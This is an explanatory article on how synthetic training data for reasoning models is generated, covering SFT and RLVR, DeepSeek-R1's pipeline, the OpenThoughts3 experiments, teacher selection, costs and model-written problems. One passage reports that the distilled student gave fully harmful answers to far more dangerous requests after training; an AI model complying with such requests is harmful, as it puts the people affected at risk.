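# How training data for reasoning models is generated automatically, what is open, and whether the pipelines are a competitive secret

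## What reasoning models are trained on

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. A trace for a competition mathematics problem can run to thousands of words and include false starts, checks and corrections. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the other leading laboratories have since built their own.

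Developers start from a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, most of it from the web. Turning the base model into a reasoning model takes more specialized material: problems, worked solutions, and automatic ways to check answers. Programs and other models now write most of this material, so it is called synthetic data. A data pipeline is the ordered set of steps, prompts, code and filters that turns raw sources into a training set.

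### One problem, two kinds of training item

Developers train on this material in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, each scored by an automatic check. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models.

The question "How much is 5+4?" can be used for both. It comes from a prompt in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1. As an SFT item, the question is paired with a complete response for the model to copy, which consists of a short trace that starts at 5, adds 4 and gets 9, followed by a tidy solution with the 9 in a box. Training adjusts the model to make every token of that response, including the trace, more probable.

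The RLVR item contains the question and a verifier, but no worked solution. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Here it could be a few lines of code that find the number in the box, compare it with the stored answer 9, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model can write anything before the box.

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, turns such scores into a training signal by comparing attempts at the same question. The model writes a group of attempts, 16 in R1's case, and attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ receives the value

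*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the right attempts and less likely to produce the text of the wrong ones. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A strong model gets 5+4 right every time, so the sum is usable for SFT but useless for RLVR. A question's usefulness for RLVR depends on its pass rate, the share of the model's attempts that the verifier accepts.

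Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that laboratories also reuse successful attempts from reinforcement learning as SFT examples. Training one model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher) is called distillation.

### Why people and the web do not supply enough

Before reasoning models, a few thousand good problems made a respectable dataset. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that became a standard in the field. A little over three years later, the main SFT set for R1 held 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total.

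Collecting human reasoning at this scale is slow because people seldom write down how they think. To build a pilot set, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) recorded 18 participants solving problems aloud and transcribed the recordings. Specialized subjects are harder still. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which concerns recovering a formula from a picture of a physical field, produced verified reasoning for only 1,500 of 15,000 problems, even with commercial models doing part of the drafting. It then prompted models to write more in the same manner, but their output contained invented visual evidence and gaps in logic that were hard to filter out. Models can therefore write enough reasoning, but it is of little use where bad output can't be caught.

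*DeepSeek-R1* adds the objection that human solutions tend to leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them gets no examples of those steps. The paper also argues that imitation limits a model to the level of its examples. These arguments favor DeepSeek's own method, which does without human traces, but the results described below give them some support.

Web text has a similar gap. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe it as the compressed end product of a much longer thought process. They tested the idea by training a small model of 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a limited stock of mathematical web pages. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, read each page in pieces and added the background knowledge and steps it had skipped. The small model solved 5.7% of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems,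 when trained on the raw pages, and 25.4% when trained on the pages with the additions. In a control where GPT-4o-mini only paraphrased the pages in a step-by-step style, the small model solved 19.4%. Much of the gain therefore came from having a better model rewrite the text at all, and about six points came from restoring the missing thoughts. The approach is still in use, and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) contains a prompt with nearly the same instructions.

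Web text does contain some reasoning, however. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and its researchers say the mathematical and code-related pages contained a substantial amount of step-by-step reasoning. Some pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To check that reinforcement learning works without text from earlier reasoning models, the researchers ran it on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Web text seems to contain enough reasoning for a model to sometimes reach right answers, and reinforcement learning can build on that.

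### From STaR to o1

The idea of having a model write its own reasoning examples predates reasoning models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to avoid hand-written reasoning, which they considered too expensive to collect for every interesting problem. They started with the public 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, a set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples to show the format. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, had it try again, and removed the hint from the saved example. They then fine-tuned the original model on all the saved examples and repeated the cycle, using the improved model to write the next set.

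On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, this loop brought GPT-J to 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. GPT-J scored 12.5 points lower when it was trained to give answers without reasoning. The filter is crude because a model can pick the right one of five options by luck or for a bad reason, and the faulty reasoning then goes into the training set. Zelikman and colleagues showed that keeping only the successes approximates a reinforcement-learning objective with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLVR later used the same reward on a far larger scale.

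STaR still needed a supply of questions with answers. In *Self-Instruct*, published in December of the same year, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a model generate the tasks as well. They started a pool with 175 handwritten tasks as seeds (existing problems or documents from which new problems are generated). At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and asked for more. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. A new instruction was added to the pool only if its word overlap with every existing one was below a set threshold.

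The pool grew to 52,445 instructions. Fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations. One of the researchers inspected 200 samples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. In 54% of the samples, every part was valid. Most of the tasks were everyday ones, such as rewriting a text or drafting a letter, where an imperfect example still teaches the format. The pipeline could not check whether an answer was true. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem does more harm, so later pipelines for reasoning put much effort into verifiers.

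OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 12, 2024) reported the results of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved an average of 74% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. The post described the method only in outline, and OpenAI showed users a summary of each reasoning trace instead of the trace itself, citing competitive advantage among other reasons. Outsiders therefore had only the few example traces that OpenAI published.

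### How DeepSeek trained R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with its reasoning traces visible. The paper also describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the base model with reinforcement learning and no SFT. Simple rules rewarded correct answers and reasoning placed between the proper markers. The questions had to be checkable, so the 26,000 mathematics questions in DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning data included no proofs. During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its traces grew longer and contained more reconsideration of earlier steps. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek developed R1 to keep the reasoning ability while making the traces easier to read.

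| Step | Material | Method | AIME 2024 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples | Thousands of cleaned-up traces | SFT | 59.0% |
| First reinforcement learning | Checkable questions | Rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| Filtered samples | About 800,000 responses | SFT, from the base model again | 78.1% |
| Second reinforcement learning | Checkable questions and general requests | Rules, plus models that score helpfulness and safety | 79.8% |

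To create the starting examples for R1, DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each question several times, kept the correct and readable responses, and used its general-purpose model V3 to polish them. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a model rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the model's output. Training on this small set made R1 more pleasant to read but worse at mathematics than R1-Zero. The first round of reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss.

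DeepSeek then used the model from that round to generate several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones, judging them by rules where possible and otherwise by having V3 compare the response with a reference answer. Filters removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which DeepSeek added some 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general matters. The next SFT step started from the original base model, so the first two steps influenced the final R1 only through these samples. DeepSeek puts the cost of creating its SFT data at 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at rental prices, out of $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together. The $10,000 excludes the cost of the base model and of the reinforcement learning that made it possible to generate good samples.

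DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller models from the open Qwen and Llama families, without reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead gave a base model of the same size more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0%. For a small model, training on a stronger model's outputs took less compute than reinforcement learning and produced better results.

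### Why visible traces set off replication

That comparison and R1's open traces explain the rush that followed. Anyone with a list of problems and some computing power could now run R1, collect its traces, and discard those with wrong answers to get the kind of training set DeepSeek had found so effective. DeepSeek had already done the expensive step of producing a capable teacher. o1 could not be used this way because it showed only a summary of its reasoning, which does not contain the steps a student model needs to imitate.

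On February 6, 2025, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1* (2025) announced 1.4 million tasks with verifiers and invited volunteers to lend computers to generate R1's answers to them. Hugging Face's *Open R1*, a project to rebuild the missing pieces of DeepSeek's pipeline, released 220,000 traces four days later and a broader set of 350,000 in May. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the broader set scored 52.7% on the AIME, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size in the same tests. It scored lower on an easier mathematics benchmark, 89.0% to 93.5%, and slightly higher in science and coding. Another group, OpenThoughts, later published a complete pipeline. These projects reproduced DeepSeek's distilled models, which is much easier than reproducing R1.

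All these pipelines follow the same steps. They start with a problem, either taken from an exam archive or web forum or generated from a seed by a program or model. A teacher then writes one or more answers with their traces. For RLVR, a reference answer or a set of tests is enough, since the model in training will make its own attempts. A verifier checks the answers and rejects the wrong ones. Developers then remove duplicates and problems that are too easy or too hard. They also remove anything that overlaps with the tests they will later use to measure the model, which is called decontamination. The remaining data is used for SFT, RLVR or both, and the resulting model can serve as the teacher for the next round, as R1-Zero did for R1.

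## One complete public pipeline, stage by stage

OpenThoughts, a collaboration of university and company researchers, released its third reasoning dataset, OpenThoughts3, in June 2025. The pipeline follows the steps described above. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments that measure the effect of each of six stages: finding questions, mixing sources, filtering questions, removing duplicates and sampling several answers per question, filtering answers, and choosing a teacher.

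### How the experiments worked

For each variant of a stage, Guha and colleagues produced 31,600 question-answer pairs, which is halfway between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. They fine-tuned the same student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, separately on each set and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. Three cover contest mathematics (AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500), three cover competitive programming (CodeElo, CodeForces and a year of LiveCodeBench problems), and two cover science (GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and JEEBench, which is drawn from an Indian engineering entrance exam).

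A recipe chosen over a thousand runs can overfit the tests used to choose it. The researchers therefore set aside four benchmarks until the experiments were over: AIME 2025, the February 2025 HMMT contest, later LiveCodeBench problems, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They also used matching rules to remove test questions from the training sets. In a trial on 3,092 deliberately contaminated questions, the rules missed 12.

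The researchers worked through the stages in order, using the best option from each stage in the next. This kept the number of experiments manageable, but it can miss choices that work well only in combination. For example, they compared teacher models last, so R1 wrote the answers in all the earlier comparisons.

Another weakness of the ranking is that it used the average over all subjects, so a code source gained credit if its student also improved at science. A check in the paper's appendix suggests that this advantage disappears once science data is added. Students trained on two different code datasets scored 47.3% and 36.7% on GPQA Diamond, but when the researchers mixed each dataset with the same science dataset, both students scored 52.7%.

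In June 2026 the project published similar experiments on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, such as repairing a program from the command line. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 examples per variant and a newer student, Qwen3-8B. The results help show which findings hold more widely and which are specific to one student and one type of problem.

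### Finding questions

Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of code questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. People wrote some of the questions for forums and contests, and models generated others from a bare prompt or from a seed such as a web page. R1 wrote a new answer to every question, even those that already had one, so the differences between the student models come from the questions.

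Students trained on the best code source averaged 38.8 over the eight benchmarks, while those trained on the worst averaged 21.6. In a related comparison of five sets of 31,600 items, again with R1 writing all the answers, the students' LiveCodeBench scores ranged from 0.6% to 44.4%.

The top code source was Code Golf, a Stack Exchange forum where people compete to solve puzzles with the shortest possible program. OpenCodeReasoning, a collection built on competitive programming questions, came second overall but did slightly better than Code Golf on the code benchmarks alone. Training on questions that a model had written from the MATH training problems gave a score of 58.8 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.5 for human contest problems from the NuminaMath collection. Whether a person or a model had written the questions did not predict how useful they were.

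One of the two best science sources came from organic chemistry textbooks, most of them under full copyright. A Gemini model transcribed the PDFs. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the questions, split those with several parts, and added any context a question needed to make sense on its own. It also discarded questions that required a missing figure and questions outside organic chemistry. About 46,200 questions remained.

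The researchers also looked for existing reasoning traces on the web by training a classifier to recognize text like R1's and running it over a large web corpus. The closest matches they examined, including a worked textbook exercise about the price of snacks, looked nothing like a reasoning model's traces.

### Mixing sources

After ranking the sources, the researchers built datasets from the best one, two, four, eight and sixteen, taking an equal share from each. For code, two sources gave the highest average (41.3), followed by one (39.9), four (38.6), eight (37.0) and sixteen (36.4). One or two sources also worked best for mathematics and science. The final recipe uses one source for mathematics and two each for code and science.

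Guha and colleagues conclude that source quality matters more than diversity. Their experiment can't fully separate the two, because every source they added ranked below the ones already in the mix. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar problem with adding more data. Doubling a diverse training set of mixed quality barely changed the student's average score and lowered its mathematics score by 4.92%, while adding 0.4% more examples of high quality raised the average.

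For agents, a single source was too narrow. Raoof and colleagues tested 95 ways of obtaining tasks. The best was a source of synthetic bug-fixing tasks, but a student trained on it alone solved 30.7% of a set of software repairs and only 4.5% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Mixing in the next three sources raised the Terminal-Bench score to 8.2% and only slightly lowered the software repair score. With 100,000 examples and a larger student, sixteen sources again did worse than four. The right number of sources seems to depend on how many skills the student has to learn, and in both projects it was small.

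### Filtering questions

Some sources contain millions of questions, and answering all of them would cost too much, so the researchers compared several ways of choosing which to keep. Two methods were borrowed from the preparation of ordinary web text. One used small word-based classifiers, and the other scored how similar two texts are in meaning. Two others used a language model and worked better.

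For code, the best method was to have GPT-4o-mini grade each question's difficulty and keep the hardest. The grades do reflect difficulty. In an earlier test on mathematics questions graded from 1 to 10, R1 solved more than 75% of the questions at grade 1 and fewer than 57% at grade 10. For mathematics and science, Guha and colleagues got the best results with a simpler method. They had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question and kept the questions that drew the longest responses. Neither method requires a reference answer. The best filters beat random selection by about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in code.

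The length filter worked again for agents. Tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses gave a student model an average score of 17.4, against 14.1 for random tasks. Raoof and colleagues also tried the tasks with the shortest responses, which gave 16.0. That is within the likely error of the random result, but the score should have fallen if short responses mark easy tasks and easy tasks are bad training material, so difficulty may not explain why the filter works. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) places itself among studies finding that no rule for selecting by difficulty is best in every setting. The filters chosen for OpenThoughts3 may therefore suit a 7-billion-parameter student better than a larger one.

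### Sixteen answers to each question

A teacher model answers the same question differently each time, so a developer can enlarge a dataset without finding more questions. Guha and colleagues compared 1, 4 and 16 answers per question, and combined each with three ways of handling duplicate questions: keeping them, removing exact copies, and removing near copies as well. Every dataset had 31,600 items, so one with 16 answers per question covers only about 1,975 questions.

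This loss of variety did almost no harm. In science, all nine combinations scored between 34.2 and 36.2. In mathematics, 4 answers per question with exact copies removed came first, and 16 answers came second. The researchers chose 16 for every subject because it produces sixteen times as much data from a good source. They removed exact copies in mathematics and science but not in code.

Several answers to one problem can show the student several ways of solving it. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) compared training on three selected solutions per problem with training on one. The two students did about equally well on a single attempt, but with 16 attempts, the three-solution student's share of problems solved at least once was 2.8% higher on average and 5.0% higher on AIME 2024. Choosing solutions that differed from each other also worked better than using 16 unselected ones. *OpenMMReasoner*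 (2025), which trained models on problems with images, also found that more varied answers to the same questions improved reasoning.

When Raoof and colleagues collected more attempts at the same agent tasks, performance stopped improving between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. They then had a model rewrite the 997 tasks in their smallest source into more than 21,000 versions, and scores rose again on all three benchmarks, although the underlying problems were the same. At 10,000 examples, rewriting tasks had brought no reliable benefit. A shortage of questions may therefore matter only in large datasets, so the 31,600-item experiments could not detect it.

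### Why filtering the answers did not help

Most pipelines discard wrong answers, as DeepSeek did for R1 and OpenThoughts did for the mathematics and code in its first dataset. To test this practice fairly, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and drew 31,600 from the answers that remained. As a control, they drew 31,600 at random.

With the mathematics data, the random draw gave an average score of 41.6. Keeping the shortest answers and removing non-English answers each gave 41.1, and having a GPT model verify the answers gave 40.0. Removing answers with long paragraphs, as DeepSeek had done, gave 38.0, mostly because the student became worse at code. A few filters scored higher in code and science, but training on all 63,200 answers did about as well as any of them. The final pipeline therefore does not filter answers.

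Wrong answers are surprisingly harmless. One likely reason is that a correctness filter makes the remaining set easier as well as more accurate, which undoes part of the previous stage. R1 fails more often on hard questions, so even a perfect filter would remove more than 43% of its answers at the highest difficulty grade and less than 25% at the lowest.

The checks also miss useful material. Automatically comparing final answers cannot verify a proof, but when the researchers removed the proof questions from their first dataset, the student's average fell from 41.9 to 39.4. For code, they had GPT-4o-mini write a test for each program and kept the programs that passed. A student trained on those programs scored slightly lower on all three code benchmarks than one trained on a random sample. A trace that ends in a wrong number can still contain thousands of tokens of sensible work. A small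 student may learn mainly how to set out a problem, try an approach and check it, which depends less on whether the final number is right.

A larger student gave the opposite result. On the first OpenThoughts dataset, leaving out verification raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student from 41.9 to 45.0 but lowered that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 64.5 to 62.1. Plausibly, the larger model already knows the general style of reasoning, so errors in the content harm it more. This is only one comparison at each size, but it is enough to make "do not filter" a poor general rule. These findings also apply only to SFT, because RLVR requires a verifier.

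Filtering may matter more in subjects where the teacher is weak. R1 correctly classified the ideological direction of 73.9% of US Supreme Court opinions. The researchers had R1 label 2,000 opinions five times each and kept only the traces whose label matched the majority vote. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on these traces reached 81.9%, up from 27.1% before training and above its teacher. Filtering with expert labels instead of the majority vote gave 82.8%. No student was trained on unfiltered traces, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from filtering.

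### Why a stronger model can be a worse teacher

The last stage compared three teachers: R1, which has 671 billion parameters; QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba; and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. QwQ-32B was the best teacher in every subject. Students trained on its answers to code questions averaged 44.2, against 42.3 for those trained on R1's. For mathematics questions, the averages were 44.2 and 41.6. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was far behind, at about 30. It often left out the markers that identify a block of code, so the testing software counted its programs as wrong.

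QwQ-32B, which Guha and colleagues describe as the weaker model, averaged 64.2% over the twelve benchmarks, only slightly below R1's 65.3%. R1's lead came mainly from CodeElo and the two science tests, while QwQ-32B did better on the AIME in both years and on both sets of LiveCodeBench problems. Since QwQ-32B is slightly better at contest mathematics, it is not very surprising that it was also the better teacher of it.

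Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in a broader study, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had 11 teachers answer the same 5,000 mathematics problems, trained five students on each teacher's answers, and repeated the procedure three times. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks for six of the teachers and three of the students.

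| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5-7B as student | Llama-3.1-8B as student | Qwen3-14B as student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 35.2 | 14.5 | 54.1 |

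QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 for four of the five students, although its lead with Qwen3-14B was only 0.3 points. R1 was better for the Llama student. A teacher with 4 billion parameters matched or nearly matched the best results in the table, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was a poor teacher despite its high score. QwQ-32B probably benefits from belonging to the same model family, Qwen, as four of the five students.

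Yang and colleagues explain the pattern by how well a trace fits the student. Before training, the student assigns a probability *p* to each token of the teacher's trace. The *surprisal* of a token is −log *p*, so improbable tokens have high surprisal. The token also has a *rank*, which is 1 if the student considered it the most likely next token, 2 if it was the second most likely, and so on. The researchers divide one total by the other:

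rank-surprisal ratio = sum of the ranks of all tokens / sum of their surprisals.

A low ratio means that the student would seldom have written the trace itself but ranked its tokens near the top of the list. Such a trace teaches something new in a form the student can absorb. Among the six teachers compared in detail for the Qwen2.5-7B student, Magistral-Small produced the traces with the lowest average surprisal, 0.55. They were familiar to the student, taught it little more, and led to a score of 47.6. GPT-OSS-20B's traces were very unfamiliar, with a surprisal of 1.36 and a ratio of 3.83, and led to a score of 42.7. Qwen3-8B's traces had a moderate surprisal of 0.65 and the lowest ratio, 2.89, and led to the best score, 52.0. Across the five students, the rank correlation between the ratio and performance after training averaged 0.86 in absolute value. Choosing teachers and individual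 traces by the ratio also beat the existing methods.

Other researchers agree that fit matters but measure it differently. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) reports that the student's probabilities predict the best teacher when each step is scored using only the few sentences before it, but predict the opposite when scored over the whole trace. In *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), Jin, Yang and colleagues have each teacher restate a problem in up to 100 tokens, then choose the teacher to whose wording the student assigns the highest probability. This method again picked QwQ-32B for their medical and mathematics data. All these methods need only a small sample of text from each teacher, so a developer can compare teachers before paying for a full dataset.

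Stronger 2026 models were not always better teachers either. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers for agent tasks and found that GPT-5.3-Codex had the best benchmark results but produced the worst student. That student averaged 11.9, while one taught by a compressed version of the open model GLM-4.7 averaged 18.2. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI, as with o1, does not show the full traces. In the experiments with images, however, *OpenMMReasoner* found that a strong teacher improved the student substantially.

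### The finished dataset

Guha and colleagues used the winning choices to build the full dataset of 850,000 mathematics items, 250,000 code items and 100,000 science items. They began with 3 million mathematics questions so that enough would remain after filtering. QwQ-32B wrote all the answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the dataset to produce OpenThinker3-7B, and compared it with R1-Distill-7B, DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

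| Benchmark | OpenThinker3-7B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 93.5 | 92.0 |
| MATH500 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
| CodeElo | 31.0 | 19.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 | 64.5 | 48.7 |
| CodeForces | 32.2 | 21.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.7 | 33.2 |
| JEEBench | 72.4 | 50.4 |
| AIME 2025 (held out) | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (held out) | 42.7 | 25.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 (held out) | 51.7 | 34.5 |
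| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (held out) | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| Average of all twelve | 55.3 | 42.9 |

OpenThinker3-7B leads DeepSeek's model by 15 to 18 points on three of the four held-out benchmarks, so the recipe also works on tests that weren't used to select it. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, on which the student model had scored 12.7% before any reasoning training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, since DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples and started from a different Qwen model.

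Training on OpenThoughts3, which contains no safety examples, improved the student's reasoning but made it less safe. The student gave fully harmful answers to 14.5% of the dangerous requests in a safety benchmark before training and to 55.5% afterwards. Like other distilled models, OpenThinker3-7B was also unreliable on simple logic puzzles. Its success rate changed sharply when the researchers altered only the numbers.

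OpenThoughts still describes OpenThoughts3 as its best reasoning recipe, and its newer work is on agents. Its first agent release, *OpenThinker-Agent-v1*, included datasets for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A Qwen3-32B student trained on the June 2026 dataset of 100,000 examples averaged 44.8% on seven agent benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier model of that size with open data.

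### What the traces cost

The cost of writing the answers is the number of questions, times the answers per question, times the tokens per answer, times the price per token. In a sample of 12,000 items from OpenThoughts3, the traces averaged about 11,600 tokens. The 1.2 million items come from about 75,000 questions, so the total is

75,000 questions × 16 answers × 11,600 tokens ≈ 13.9 billion tokens,

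about three times the size of R1's SFT set. Every dollar charged per million tokens therefore adds about $13,900 to the bill.

There are two ways to estimate the actual cost. During the experiments, Guha and colleagues paid DeepSeek roughly $300 for each set of 31,600 answers, just under one cent per answer. At that rate, 1.2 million answers would cost about $11,400. For the final dataset they ran QwQ-32B themselves, which took 22,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek used to estimate R1's cost, that is $44,000, or about $3.20 per million tokens. Both estimates leave out the cost of filtering the questions. A single training run of OpenThinker3-7B took another 25,000 hours on older A100 processors.

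Finding the recipe cost more than using it. A thousand experiments at $300 each would cost $300,000 for answers alone, though the true figure is probably lower because some experiments could share answers. Anyone who adopts the published recipe avoids most of this expense.

Shorter traces would take less compute, but the student learns less from them. The researchers cut the passages where the teacher reconsiders its work, which shortened the average trace from 11,600 tokens to about 330 and lowered the student's average on four benchmarks from 51.4 to 26.3. When they instead kept traces whole but dropped those longer than 8,192 tokens, the student averaged 42.3, although this also made the dataset smaller.

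A more promising way to save computation is to choose the questions before generating full answers. Jin and colleagues started with 192,000 mathematics questions and had the teacher write only the first 100 tokens of each answer. They estimated each question's difficulty by slightly changing the student's parameters and measuring how low a probability the student then assigned to these openings, and they dropped the easier questions. They extended the remaining answers to 1,000 tokens, grouped those that would teach the student similar things, and completed only a balanced selection. A student trained on the 5,000 finished examples matched one trained on the 89,000 mathematics items in the first OpenThoughts dataset, using about one fifty-third of the computation.

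Some of that saving may come from the teacher, because Jin and colleagues used QwQ-32B, while the older dataset came from R1. The older dataset is also much easier to match than OpenThoughts3. The model trained on it scored 29.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 69.0% for OpenThinker3-7B. Many of the scores in the OpenThoughts3 experiments were still rising at around a million examples.

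## Problems written by language models

When a collection of questions runs out or becomes too easy, a developer can have a model write more. Guha and colleagues found that model-written mathematics questions could be as useful as human-written ones. The model can start from an existing problem, a known answer, a document or a list of concepts, and this choice largely determines what goes wrong.

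### Rewriting an existing problem

If a language model rewrites a problem without changing its answer, nobody has to solve the new problem. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, had OpenAI's o3 rewrite MATH problems in three ways meant to keep the answer. It added an irrelevant story, invented a term for a central concept and restated the problem with it, or replaced a number with a small problem whose solution is that number. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.6% on six mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning on the original problems, and 41.0% after training on both the original and rewritten problems, although part of the gain may come from having more problems. If a rewrite accidentally changes the answer, training rewards wrong solutions.

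Other prompts also require a new answer. *RIDE* (2025) instructs the model to write a significantly harder version of a problem and suggests adding calculation, hidden conditions, advanced concepts or distracting information. The new problem can't be a proof or have multiple sub-questions, and the model must return it with a short solution and one unique answer. That answer becomes the reference, so a mistake in the model's solution ends up in the training set.

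Rewriting can also make a problem easier, which helps when the model in training never solves the original. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) prompts a language model with such a problem and a verified solution, and asks for two or three easier problems that teach the skills it requires. To test whether the easier problems help, a model studies them with their solutions and then tries the original again.

Models sometimes make unrequested changes when they rewrite problems. During the development of *DéjàQ* (2026), small models occasionally translated English problems into Spanish or mixed the two languages, though the mathematics stayed valid.

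### Building a problem backwards

A model can also turn a problem around, so that the old answer becomes a given and one of the old givens becomes the answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, automated this in four steps:

1. Pick a number *v* in the problem at random and hide it.
2. Add the original answer *y* to the problem as a known fact, and ask for the hidden number.
3. Have a model rewrite the result as a natural problem that does not reveal *v*.
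4. Have a model solve the new problem or report that it has several answers or gives *v* away. Keep the problem only if the solution equals *v*.

The correct answer is known from the start, but the problem may still be bad. For example, if the hidden number is a date or another incidental detail, nothing in the problem determines it.

To test the method, Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 problems from GSM8K, reversed each one, and trained four small models on the originals plus the reversed versions. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on each original twice. The reversed problems gave better results in 17 of 24 comparisons. Many of the differences were below one point, but Qwen2.5-3B scored 48.5% on a MATH test set with the reversed problems and 46.2% with the duplicates.

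There are other ways to work backwards. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) also has a model start from an intermediate result and infer what must have led to it, or insert an error into a solution for the student to find. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a program known to be correct and has a model describe a problem that the program solves. The description can still contain flaws, so a later step solves the problem again and repairs the description.

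### One seed, two methods

Small changes can spoil a problem such as "How many positive divisors does 6! have?" Since 6! = 720 = 2⁴ × 3² × 5, the answer is 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. The seed and the first rewrite below come from *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026); the other rows are illustrations.

| Method | New problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
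| Rewriting | How many positive divisors of 10! are perfect squares? | Sound and harder |
| Rewriting | How many divisors does 6! have? | Ambiguous: 30, or 60 if negative divisors count |
| Rewriting | What is the largest divisor of 6! that is a multiple of 7? | Unsolvable: there is none |
| Backwards | The number *n*! has 30 positive divisors. What is *n*? | Sound: *n* = 6 |
| Backwards | A number has 30 positive divisors. What is it? | Ambiguous: 720 and 2²⁹ both fit, as do infinitely many others |
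| Backwards | The number *n*! = 720 has 30 positive divisors. What is *n*? | Too easy: the divisor count is unnecessary |

Ambiguous problems are especially harmful in RLVR. If the stored answer to one is 720, the verifier marks 2²⁹ as wrong even though it is right under another reading of the problem.

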